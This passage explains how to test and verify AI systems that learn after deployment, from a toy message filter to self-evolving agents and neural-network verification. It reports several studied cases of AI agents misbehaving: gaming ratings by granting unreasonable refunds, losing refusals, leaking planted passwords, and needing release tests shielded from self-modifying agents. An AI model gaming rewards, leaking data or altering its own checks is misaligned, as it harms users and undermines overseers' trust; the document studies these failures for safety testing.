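The bound covers the whole period and doesn't limit how bad any single version can be. The filter could make 150 wrong decisions in a row in one afternoon, match the best fixed threshold for the rest of the 10,000 messages and still stay within the bound. The best fixed threshold may also be poor. If users receive only one kind of message and want it blocked the first 5,000 times and allowed the next 5,000, every fixed threshold is wrong half the time, and the bound permits about 5,152 mistakes. Regret also counts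 all mistakes equally, so blocking a message from a hospital adds no more to it than letting an advertisement through.

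## Why can the whole system fail when its parts pass?

Suppose the message filter's data interpretation passes all of its tests, and so does its learning procedure. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. Data interpretation turned the users' feedback into the right features and labels.
2. The learning procedure computed the right update from them.
3. Therefore the next version is acceptable.

Passing both sets of tests doesn't show that the next version will work, because the tests cover only examples that the filter received, and the next version must also handle messages unlike any of them. To conclude that it will work, a tester must also assume that the examples cover the cases that matter and that the learning objective matches what people want. The learning objective is the quantity that the procedure is built to improve, such as the share of decisions that users leave uncorrected.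 Learning must also succeed, but a tester can measure that on the examples.

Component tests don't show whether the reward captures everything users want. Cursor's coding model, for instance, learned to put off risky edits because its reward left out part of what programmers wanted, and flawless training code would not have prevented this.

### When feedback runs one way

In most of the examples so far, recipients could find a blocked message and release it. But people may never open the folder that holds blocked messages. If nobody does, the filter still gets reports of the fraud it let through, but no corrections for the genuine messages it blocked. In the points filter, reports add points and only releases remove them, so without releases the points can only rise.

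Take the original points (2 for a link, 1 each for an unknown sender and a request for payment, with blocking at 3). Three frauds get through, and the recipients report each one:

| Fraud that got through | Score | Link | Unknown sender | Payment request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment request from an unknown sender | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Link from a contact's stolen account | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain message from an unknown sender | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

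The last three columns show the points after each report. The filter now blocks every message with a link and every message from an unknown sender, although all three labels and all three updates were correct.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive the next week. All 50 frauds and 300 of the genuine messages contain a link or come from an unknown sender, so the filter blocks all 350. Recipients see only the other 650, which are all genuine, so they have nothing to report. The filter was wrong about 30% of the week's messages, but corrections have fallen to zero, which anyone using them to measure quality would take for success. The filter can't recover either, because nobody releases a message they haven't seen.

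The filter's labelling rule would still pass its ten tests. It correctly leaves the blocked messages unlabelled, since nobody has judged them. The failure comes from a feedback loop, in which the filter's decisions determine which examples it learns from next.

One remedy is to deliver a small random share of the messages that the filter would block, with a warning attached. At 2%, seven of the 350 would arrive each week. About six of them would be genuine, which would soon bring the points down. About one fraud a week would also reach an inbox, at least until the filter improves.

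### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even with feedback on every message, the data may not determine which version is right. In the earlier example, the same two wanted messages produced different tables depending on which arrived first. Both tables give 2 points for text in capitals and 1 for a link. One also gives 1 point for a request for payment and none for an unknown sender, while the other does the reverse.

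These tables disagree only about messages in capitals that have no link and exactly one of the two remaining features. If a tester compares the tables on 3,000 messages held out from training, and none is of this kind, the tables get identical scores. Then a water company in the recipient's contacts sends a payment reminder in capitals, and one table blocks it while the other lets it through. When a grandmother sends a message in capitals from a new phone number, the table that blocked the reminder lets her message through and the other blocks it.

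Researchers call a learning problem underspecified when several versions do equally well on the available data but behave differently in use. In the filter, the order of two messages determined which version the users got. In a neural network, the random seed can determine it, and vastly many versions may do equally well. A system that retrains every week could therefore treat the water company differently from one week to the next, even though its test score stayed the same and the disagreement rate on the held-out messages was zero.

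A tester can find the filter's problem by comparing the two tables on all 16 combinations of the four features. The tables give different decisions for exactly two combinations, and someone must then say which decision is right. Nobody can list all the combinations for a language model, so testers have to guess which situations might make two versions with equal scores behave differently.

### Forgetting

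Later learning can overwrite what the system learned from an earlier example. The points filter is prone to this because different kinds of message share the same few numbers. When a recipient releases a parcel notice, the filter takes a point off links in fraudulent messages too. A neural network also uses the same weights for many tasks, which is why Liu and colleagues' language model lost most of what it had learned for its first task after five later updates.

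Testers can catch lost skills by rerunning old test questions, but they are more likely to miss a loss unrelated to the new task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools, before and after they trained themselves. One agent learned to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. In the paper's examples, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing pages before this training, but carried out the instructions and clicked on the pages afterwards.

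Shao and colleagues also tracked two models that trained for 200 steps on coding problems the models had invented. Every ten steps, the researchers gave them a standard set of harmful requests, and the share of safe answers drifted downwards. The researchers note that safety can decline even when the invented problems contain nothing explicitly harmful. A plausible explanation is that coding problems give a model no occasion to refuse, so the training did nothing to preserve refusals. Further safety training raised one such model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

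### Sound parts, unsafe use

Agents can also build some of their own parts. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, an agent received two similar-looking tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and the agent might write a reusable tool for it. The second needed more care, because this archive might contain a file path designed to place a file outside the chosen folder.

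Across 25 such pairs and eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. Tests of the tools alone would have missed nearly half of the unsafe results. The split depends on how another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified each failure.

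A change in how the parts fit together can have the same effect. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, an automatic optimiser rearranged the steps of a coding agent to raise its score on programming problems. The winning arrangement made three independent attempts at each problem and then produced a final answer from them. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new arrangement looked innocuous. This could happen without any change to the model. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of refusing, and the agent refuses only when all three attempts do, it will refuse 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8%. Three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match with the observed 5.6% may be partly luck. But the researchers also found that the final step tended to favour the more detailed solution, even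 when it was the more harmful one.

### Testing over sampled histories

To catch failures like these, a tester has to run the whole system and let it learn. Because nobody can try every history, the tester samples some:

1. Write a program that generates messages and simulates users who respond to the filter's decisions.
2. Start the filter from the version intended for release and let it learn from them.
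3. At regular intervals, copy the current version, switch off learning in the copy and give it a fixed set of test messages.
4. Give the same messages to a copy that has never learned anything.
5. Repeat with many different histories.

The simulated users must respond to what the filter does. Last year's recorded corrections are reactions to last year's decisions, so they can't show whether people will complain about a message the new version hides. Switching off learning in the copy keeps the test messages out of the history.

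In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show why the fixed messages and the unchanged copy are needed. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, ending in August 2001, as the company approached collapse. The running total of unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information, rose for an assistant that stored its experience, but it also rose for one with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. In their main experiments, they therefore kept the test inputs the same and changed only how much the assistant had stored.

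### An agent that learned to give refunds

Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent over 100 rounds. In each round, a language model playing a customer described a problem or asked about a policy. The agent chose an action, such as an explanation, exchange or refund, and received a score and a comment, which went into its memory. Before each reply, it saw how often each action had succeeded, along with some past successes and failures. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, played both the customer and the agent, and its weights never changed. Every ten rounds, the experimenters measured the share of unsafe responses to ten test queries.

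The agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Every part may have worked as designed, with the memory storing the rating accurately and the software retrieving it correctly, but the assumption that a high rating means good service was wrong.

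This example is instructive, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this interactive set-up is less suited to showing statistical significance. With only ten test queries, the measured rate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. The rating instructions printed in their appendix also don't match the refund scenario. They tell the simulated customer to give a high score only if a sales representative lies about what a drone can do. If the refund experiment used similar instructions, its feedback was designed to reward bad service.

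For more control, they wrote the memories by hand in a second experiment. It covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three failures. In one medical case, the agent tells a patient who has been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. The seven models gave no unsafe responses without memories, but with them the average unsafe rate was 71.8%. Telling the agents to treat the memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the rate to 51.4%. The experiment shows that misleading records of success can cause unsafe responses, but it doesn't show how often an agent would accumulate such records by itself, because the experimenters wrote them.

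### Changing only the stored experience

In another test, Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent memories from ordinary programming work, and its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The memories may not have caused the whole drop, because the prompt had also become longer and now encouraged the agent to use its past strategies.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, examined this more carefully by keeping each model's weights fixed and changing only its stored experience. That experience came entirely from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Before each new step, software retrieved the three most relevant items and added them to the prompt. The researchers measured how often the agent carried out harmful tasks, such as pouring water over an alarm clock in the simulated household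 and turning it on.

One study tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, with and without memories collected in advance. With the memories, the rate of harmful behaviour rose in all 21 combinations of model and task set, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Some of the individual rises could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, carried out 17 of 100 harmful browser tasks without memories and 23 with them. A rise in every combination is much harder to explain by chance, even though the models shared the same test tasks.

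In another set of tests, the agents kept adding to their memories as they worked. Here Zhao and colleagues included a control for the length of the prompt. They removed the retrieved experience and expanded the general instructions to fill the same space. The table gives the percentage of the 100 browser tasks that each agent carried out:

| Model | No experience | Retrieved experience | Longer instructions instead |
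|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone doesn't explain the rise. But the control isn't entirely neutral, because the added text included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. In the household tests, two models behaved more safely with the longer instructions than with the original ones.

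Zhao and colleagues blame the content of the experience, which consists of advice on completing tasks, such as finding an object before trying to use it, and includes nothing about when to refuse. People who inspected the newly unsafe responses found that most fitted this explanation. But in the household tests, 18% to 39% of these responses, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the experience had helped the agent produce its answer in the required format. Those agents had been harmless partly because they were incompetent, so the change is a gain in ability more than a loss of caution, though it still matters to anyone who deploys them.

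The experimenters also added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agent's memory. Records of the agent refusing these tasks largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A test would need to measure both safety and completed work to detect this trade-off.

### How far the findings go

Both studies relied on language models as judges for much of their scoring. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test, and report that its verdicts correlate strongly with human ones. A judge that makes the same share of errors before and after learning has little effect on the comparison. But if the judge is more likely to call a long, complete answer unsafe, and experience makes answers longer, it can create a false difference. This is a serious concern for the rises of about two points, and less so for those of 14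 points.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested for leaks without needing a judge, by planting unique strings in an agent's password files and searching everything it wrote for them. They filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer work before giving it one of 20 tasks. In all seven combinations of model and agent software, leaks became more common as the memory grew. The size of the effect varied. With GPT-5.4, the leak rate levelled off at 10% (two of the 20 tasks) in one software package but reached 30% in another.

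The results for office assistants are milder in one respect, because stored experience didn't make every design steadily worse. Assistants that searched widely through old material became less safe as it accumulated, and their rate of memory-related violations reached roughly 30% to 50% on invented medical and university records. An assistant that relied on recent material stayed at about 10% to 20%, however long its history. These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect, because the stress test used questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run.

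*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mixed result, from tests of 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving reusable skills. All 21 saved at least some unsafe skills, but only 15 carried the harm into a new session of harmless tasks. The agents' histories included deliberately malicious tasks, so the experiment shows how harm persists more than how it begins.

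*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searched for failures. It paired each learning agent with one that didn't learn, started with safety tests that the non-learning agent passed, and revised their wording to find versions that only the learning agent failed. This is a good way to show that learning can cause failures, but it can't show how common they are. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a pool of 683 papers and found little evidence on what happens when a system resumes learning after a repair. The experiments by Shao and Zhao and their colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

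### Why a late collapse can escape

If 300 sampled histories all pass at round 50, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of such histories that lead to a detectable failure at that round. A claim about round 60 needs longer histories, because a system can pass at round 50 and fail later, and the refund agent was still behaving normally at round 50.

A failure can come late just because its trigger is rare. Suppose each round has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an event like the highly rated refund, and the agent collapses as soon as it happens. A history of 50 rounds then has a 4.9% chance of including the trigger. Twenty such histories, or 1,000 rounds in total, have a 37% chance of not including it. An agent that serves 100 customers a day would encounter it after ten days on average.

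Many short histories work as well as a few long ones when the trigger is equally likely in every round, but not when it depends on what has built up over earlier rounds. For example, the forgotten counter changes the filter's rule only after 10,000 corrections, so a million histories of 50 corrections each would never reveal the fault.

Testers can reach later stages faster by filling the memory artificially, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their routine developer work, but real use might never produce such a memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also shuffled the histories of their office assistants and found that what the assistants had stored usually mattered more than the order it arrived in. An exception was a design that arranged its memories in a tree, where the violation rate fell substantially after a full shuffle. Testers of that system would need to sample different orders as well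 as different contents.

The tests within each history can also miss a collapse. A collapsed agent that mishandles 20% of queries still has an 11% chance of answering ten in a row safely. Tests also miss a fault that appears after one test and disappears before the next. When a test catches a failure, replaying the same tasks may not reproduce it because, as Das and colleagues point out, small differences early in an agent's run can grow into quite different behaviour. Testers should therefore save each version of the agent so they can examine the one that failed and the last one that passed.

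## What can be proved about a learned program?

A fault might still occur on inputs that a tester hasn't tried, however many have been tested. For a frozen model, a mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a particular kind of failure on every input. If the message filter's features were numbers, such as the share of a message written in capitals, instead of yes/no answers, it would have infinitely many possible inputs (in exact arithmetic), too many for any list of tests to cover. A proof could still cover them all, just as a line of algebra shows that *x*² is never negative for any real number *x*.

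### Bounding the outputs

To verify a network formally, a tester states a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout that region. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input whose output breaks the condition. It returns a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer if it runs out of time or its methods are too crude.

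Many networks are built from ReLU units (rectified linear units), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The following network, adapted from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), has two of them:

output = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose the tester wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The method that takes the least computation is to bound each unit separately. Each unit gives a number between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

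The bound is loose because it allows for both units being positive at once, which can't happen. The verifier can fix this by splitting the region at *x* = 0. The second unit gives 0 when *x* is between 0 and 1, and the first gives 0 when *x* is between −1 and 0, so the output is at most 1 in each half. The two halves cover every input in the region, so the proof is complete. If the tester had asked for a limit of 0.9, the verifier could have returned *x* = 1 as a counterexample.

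Proving properties of larger networks takes many rounds of bounding and splitting, a method called branch and bound. The best tools combine this method with tighter bounds computed on graphics processors, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Why the worst case is so slow

Each ReLU unit has two cases, so verifying a network with *n* of them can take up to 2*ⁿ* separate calculations. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

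One of the competition's test sets shows why verifying ReLU networks is hard. Its designer started with logic puzzles that ask whether each variable can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is satisfied. He turned each puzzle into a ReLU network and a property that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and solving these puzzles is a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

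Most networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had previously run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faults between the tested points. Reluplex lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule during its search, then repairs the violation. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

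One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower. The network gives its best advice the lowest score. Reluplex proved the property for 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. But this took more than four and a half days, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks.

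### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each, though on different hardware. The main track had 3,373 questions about networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

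| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner had no trouble with the largest network but failed on 77 of 200 cases involving much smaller transformers. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU units. The people who set the transformer cases also deliberately made them harder by removing those that a simpler method could already prove.

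Many of the properties that can be proved concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For VGGNet-16, the changes range from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Other properties require a larger input to give a larger output, limit the error of a prediction, or require a controller to keep a drone stable. A proof of robustness around one photograph of a stop sign covers infinitely many altered versions of that photograph, but it doesn't cover a second photograph of the sign taken from across the road.

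Language models far exceed these sizes. The model in the refund experiment has about 72 billion parameters, over 500 times as many as VGGNet-16. Zheng and colleagues conclude that formal verification faces severe scaling problems when applied directly to such models. They suggest concentrating it on smaller components whose correctness people can define.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. Two established tools gave 94 and 58, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

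A clean record in the competition is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. If a tool wrongly reports a proof, they find out only when another tool produces a valid counterexample or when the question's designer knew the answer in advance. On the small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted any of these results, but the designers had already removed most questions with known counterexamples, so this set is a poor test for false proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output its proof, so that a separate program can check it.

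Rounding is a problem here, as it is for proofs about learning code. An output just inside the limit in exact arithmetic may be just outside it on a particular machine. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex did not guarantee correct results because it also rounded its own calculations. A tester can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than the system needs.

### Saying what is wanted

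A verifier can check only a condition that somebody has written down. For ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They later decided this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The verifier had correctly checked a property that did not describe what the engineers needed.

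Ordinary language is even harder to turn into conditions on numbers. The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, or a point in 30-dimensional space. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, took the smallest box containing their points, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers those rewordings and infinitely many other points, but a user's wording may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also correspond to no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples don't mean that the classifiers misclassify 61% of such questions.

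A verifier can check that the message filter blocks every message from an unknown sender that contains a link, but it can't check that the filter blocks fraud, because fraud depends on the sender's intentions and no formula on the 20 answers captures those. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that a proof about a model is useful only when engineers connect it to what the whole system has to do.

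### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, as a reason why nobody can verify programs. The theorem is about the function a program computes, which may be undefined for some inputs because the program never stops on them. A property of such functions is non-trivial if at least one computable function has it and at least one doesn't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's function has that property.

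The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every possible program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about one particular program, or from writing an algorithm for a restricted class of programs, such as frozen ReLU networks. Each of these networks performs a fixed number of steps and then stops, and in exact arithmetic it has at most 2*ⁿ* combinations of ReLU cases to examine. If the property consists of linear conditions, as most of those above do, an algorithm can always determine eventually whether it holds, but because the problem is NP-complete, this may take impractically long.

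An adaptive system can fall outside this class. Some agents write their own tools, and with unlimited memory they could write and run any program. No algorithm can then decide, for every such agent, whether some history will make it misbehave. A designer can still prove properties of a particular agent, and limiting what the agent may change can make this much easier.

### When the parameters change

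A proof about a network is a proof about particular weights. Write the small network with its output weights showing:

output = *a* × ReLU(*x*) + *b* × ReLU(−*x*)

The original has *a* = *b* = 1, and its output never exceeds 1.5 on the region. If an update raises *b* to 1.6, the output at *x* = −1 is 1.6 and the property fails. The old proof is still valid, but only for the original values.

Engineers therefore need to track which claims each update puts in doubt. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this and illustrates it with a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Each claim about the robot's safety has a link to its evidence and an estimate of the resources needed to replace that evidence. After a change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then redo the evidence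 for the last two groups. The method helps engineers keep track of the evidence, but it doesn't reduce the resources needed for each new proof, which matter a great deal when a system updates every few hours.

### Reusing an old proof

A verifier can often reuse most of a proof after a small update. Suppose the update changes *a* to 1.1 and *b* to 0.9. The verifier can split the region at *x* = 0 again without searching for a good place to split. The largest output is now 1.1 in one half and 0.9 in the other, so the property still holds.

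*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Shubham Ugare and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a verifier called IVAN. IVAN records how the original proof divided the problem, drops the splits that helped little, and starts from the rest when it checks the updated network. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

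At 2.4 times the speed, a proof that takes 24 hours would take 10. That would help a team that releases a new version every week. It would still be too slow for a filter that changes after every correction, or for Cursor's five-hour cycle, even if verifiers could handle a model as large as Cursor's. The saving also depends on the new network resembling the old one, because after a large change the old splits may be in the wrong places. If the update has made the property false, no proof exists.

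### Proving something about every version

For the small network, when *x* is between −1 and 1 and *a* and *b* are at least 0, the largest output is the larger of *a* and *b*. The property therefore holds for every such version in which neither exceeds 1.5. If the learning procedure can change only *a* and *b*, and can never raise either above 1.5, no update needs a new proof.

A condition like this is an invariant, which means that it holds at the start and every permitted update preserves it. For a more practical example, suppose a new message filter uses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *x*₁, measures how closely a link in the message matches a list of known fraudulent addresses, with 1 for an exact match. The second, *x*₂, measures how unusual the time of sending is. The filter computes

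score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and blocks the message if the score is 0.7 or more. It learns by adjusting the two weights. The designers want it to block every exact match, whatever it has learned.

They start with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0, and add a last step to the learning procedure. If an update takes *w*₁ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, this step moves it to the nearest end of the range. It does the same for *w*₂ with the range −0.1 to 0.1. The proof is then short:

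1. Both weights start within their ranges, and every update leaves them there, so they are within their ranges in every version.
2. If *x*₁ = 1, then *w*₁*x*₁ is at least 0.8.
3. Since *x*₂ is between 0 and 1 and *w*₂ is at least −0.1, *w*₂*x*₂ is at least −0.1.
4. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The argument does not depend on the history, so it holds for every history, including those in which fraudsters release each other's messages. Even ten thousand planted releases could not take *w*₁ below 0.8. The argument also holds however long the filter has been running, so it rules out a collapse at round 60 as well as at round 1.

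The proof rests on assumptions about the rest of the system. The last step must run after every update, and nothing else may change the weights. The code for that step is short enough to test thoroughly or to prove correct by machine, as researchers have done with other learning code. The blocking threshold must stay at 0.7, because a filter that could learn to raise it to 0.9 would let some exact matches through. The system must also interpret its data correctly. If the list of fraudulent addresses fails to load and the code sets *x*₁ to 0, the filter will allow the message even though the proof still holds.

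Because of rounding, 0.8 − 0.1 comes out at about 0.69999999 in 32-bit arithmetic, slightly below 0.7. Whether the filter blocks such a message therefore depends on how the program stores the threshold. The designers could avoid the problem by setting the threshold at 0.69.

### What the restriction costs

The ranges also prevent the filter from learning some useful things. If *x*₁ is 0, the score can never exceed 0.1, so the filter will allow a new kind of fraud that contains no suspicious link, however many users report it. The filter will also allow any other message with *x*₁ below 0.5, because its score must be below 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. Learning can change the filter's decisions only for messages whose *x*₁ is between 0.5 and the value for an exact match.

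The guarantee can be harmful if the designers were wrong about what to guarantee. Suppose somebody puts a charity's address on the list by mistake. Recipients repeatedly release its messages, which pushes *w*₁ down to 0.8, but the filter keeps blocking them. The lower weight also lets through a fraudulent near match with *x*₁ = 0.8, sent at an ordinary time (*x*₂ = 0), because it now scores only 0.64.

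Designers can estimate before release how many errors the guarantee adds by training one filter with the ranges and another without them on the same recorded messages. If the restricted filter misclassifies 0.3% of messages and the unrestricted one 0.2%, the guarantee adds one error per 1,000 messages. This estimate covers only the kinds of message in the recording. The number of added errors may rise later, since the restriction matters most when conditions change in ways the designers did not expect.

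The ranges restrict learning more than necessary, because they rule out many weights that would be safe. For an exact match, the lowest possible score is *w*₁ if *w*₂ is positive and *w*₁ + *w*₂ if *w*₂ is negative. The designers could instead require only that this lowest score be at least 0.7. The filter could then learn *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0.8, for example, and block messages sent at very unusual times even if they contain no link. This rule excludes only pairs of weights that violate the property.

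Separate ranges become much more restrictive as features are added. With 20 features, the other 19 could together subtract 1.9 from the score if each had a weight of −0.1. To keep the guarantee of 0.7 with *w*₁ at 0.8, none of the 19 weights could go below about −0.005, so the filter would be almost unable to learn that a feature indicates a genuine message. A rule on the sum of the negative weights is more flexible because the filter can use the whole allowance on the one or two features that matter most.

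In a deep network, small changes can also multiply from layer to layer. In a chain of ten layers with one unit each, where every weight starts at 1 and may move by 10%, a positive input can come out anywhere between 0.35 and 2.6 times its size, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. Some verifiers can now check a range of weights as well as a range of inputs, a feature that Ladner and colleagues list for a tool called NNV. Wide ranges in many layers will still tend to give loose bounds. Freezing every layer except the last avoids this, because the learned part is then a weighted sum like the filter's score. The system can then learn to weigh its existing features differently but can't learn to detect new ones.

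If a system has frozen weights and stores its experience as text, a designer could in principle treat the memory as another input and prove that a property holds whatever the memory contains. For a language model, this would mean bounding the output over every text that fits in the memory, which is far beyond current verifiers. A fixed rule outside the learned part would enforce a requirement as simple as blocking exact matches, without constraining the weights.

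## How can each update be tested before release?

Limiting a filter's weights can guarantee only properties that its designers can write as a formula. It can't guarantee that next week's version will catch more fraud than this week's, so a tester has to check each new version as it arrives. If the message filter retrains every Sunday night, a thorough update gate would hold the new version back, run a fixed set of tests on it, compare it with the current version on new messages, try it on a few users, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it.

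### From candidate to release

Retraining saves the candidate to a separate file while the current version keeps filtering. Neither version should learn anything more until the release decision, or the tester will be comparing versions that no longer exist. If the system can rewrite its own code, as some agents can, it must also be unable to change the release test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, put the test code, the test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no candidate can change. They also check that the file going into service is exactly the one that passed.

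Regression tests are a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, such as a hospital appointment reminder that must get through. They run in seconds and reveal old faults that have returned and skills that the system has lost. They can't reveal a fault in a kind of message that the set doesn't contain.

Each update should be tested on cases that the current version handles well, as well as on its past failures. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system called MOSS that tests changes to its own code against failures it met in use. MOSS also needs the user's approval for each change and restores the old version if the new one fails basic health checks. Even so, the new version may do worse on tasks that the old one handled well. Suppose the current filter is wrong about 2% of messages and the candidate corrects half of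 those errors, which improves accuracy by 1 percentage point. If the candidate also makes new errors on 1.5% of the other messages, accuracy drops by about 1.5 points, so the candidate is worse overall. On a test set of past failures, it would still score 50%, against zero for the current version. Cai and colleagues therefore accept a change only if the measured gain on failed tasks, after a deduction for sampling error, is greater than the largest loss that the tests allow on the others.

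Comparing the two versions on new messages takes little human work, because people need to judge only the messages on which the versions disagree. If both versions process 3,000 messages and disagree on 40, judging those 40 takes under seven minutes at ten seconds each. Suppose the candidate is right on 28 and the current version on 12. If the candidate were no better, it would be right on at most half of the disagreements on average, and the chance of it being right on 28 or more would be at most about 0.8%. The result is therefore good evidence of a small improvement, a net gain of 16 correct messages in 3,000. The comparison doesn't measure how many messages both versions get wrong.

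An experiment by Wu and colleagues with an image classifier shows why the test examples must be new. After one successful update, they trained a second candidate that beat the current version by 0.43 percentage points on the images they had used to choose it. They then tested both versions on 25,000 images from a separate pool. Only the candidate was right on 401 of them, and only the current version was right on 405. The apparent gain was gone, and the gate rejected the candidate.

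Trying the candidate on perhaps 1% of users can reveal what recorded messages can't, such as how people react to its decisions and whether it runs slowly on old phones. But a trial can easily miss rare faults. A fault that affects one message in 10,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in a trial of 5,000 messages. A short trial also misses faults that take time to appear. This is a particular problem for a product like Cursor's coding model, which has a new release every few hours.

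If the trial goes well, the developers extend the release in stages and keep the old version, including its stored memory, so that they can restore it, which is called rolling back. A rollback brings back the old behaviour, but it comes too late for messages the new version has already wrongly blocked. Users' corrections of the withdrawn version also remain in the data, so the developers have to decide whether the next candidate should learn from them.

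### How small errors add up

A gate that works well for one update may not work well for a long series, first because a long series gives harmful candidates more chances to pass by luck. If each harmful candidate has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

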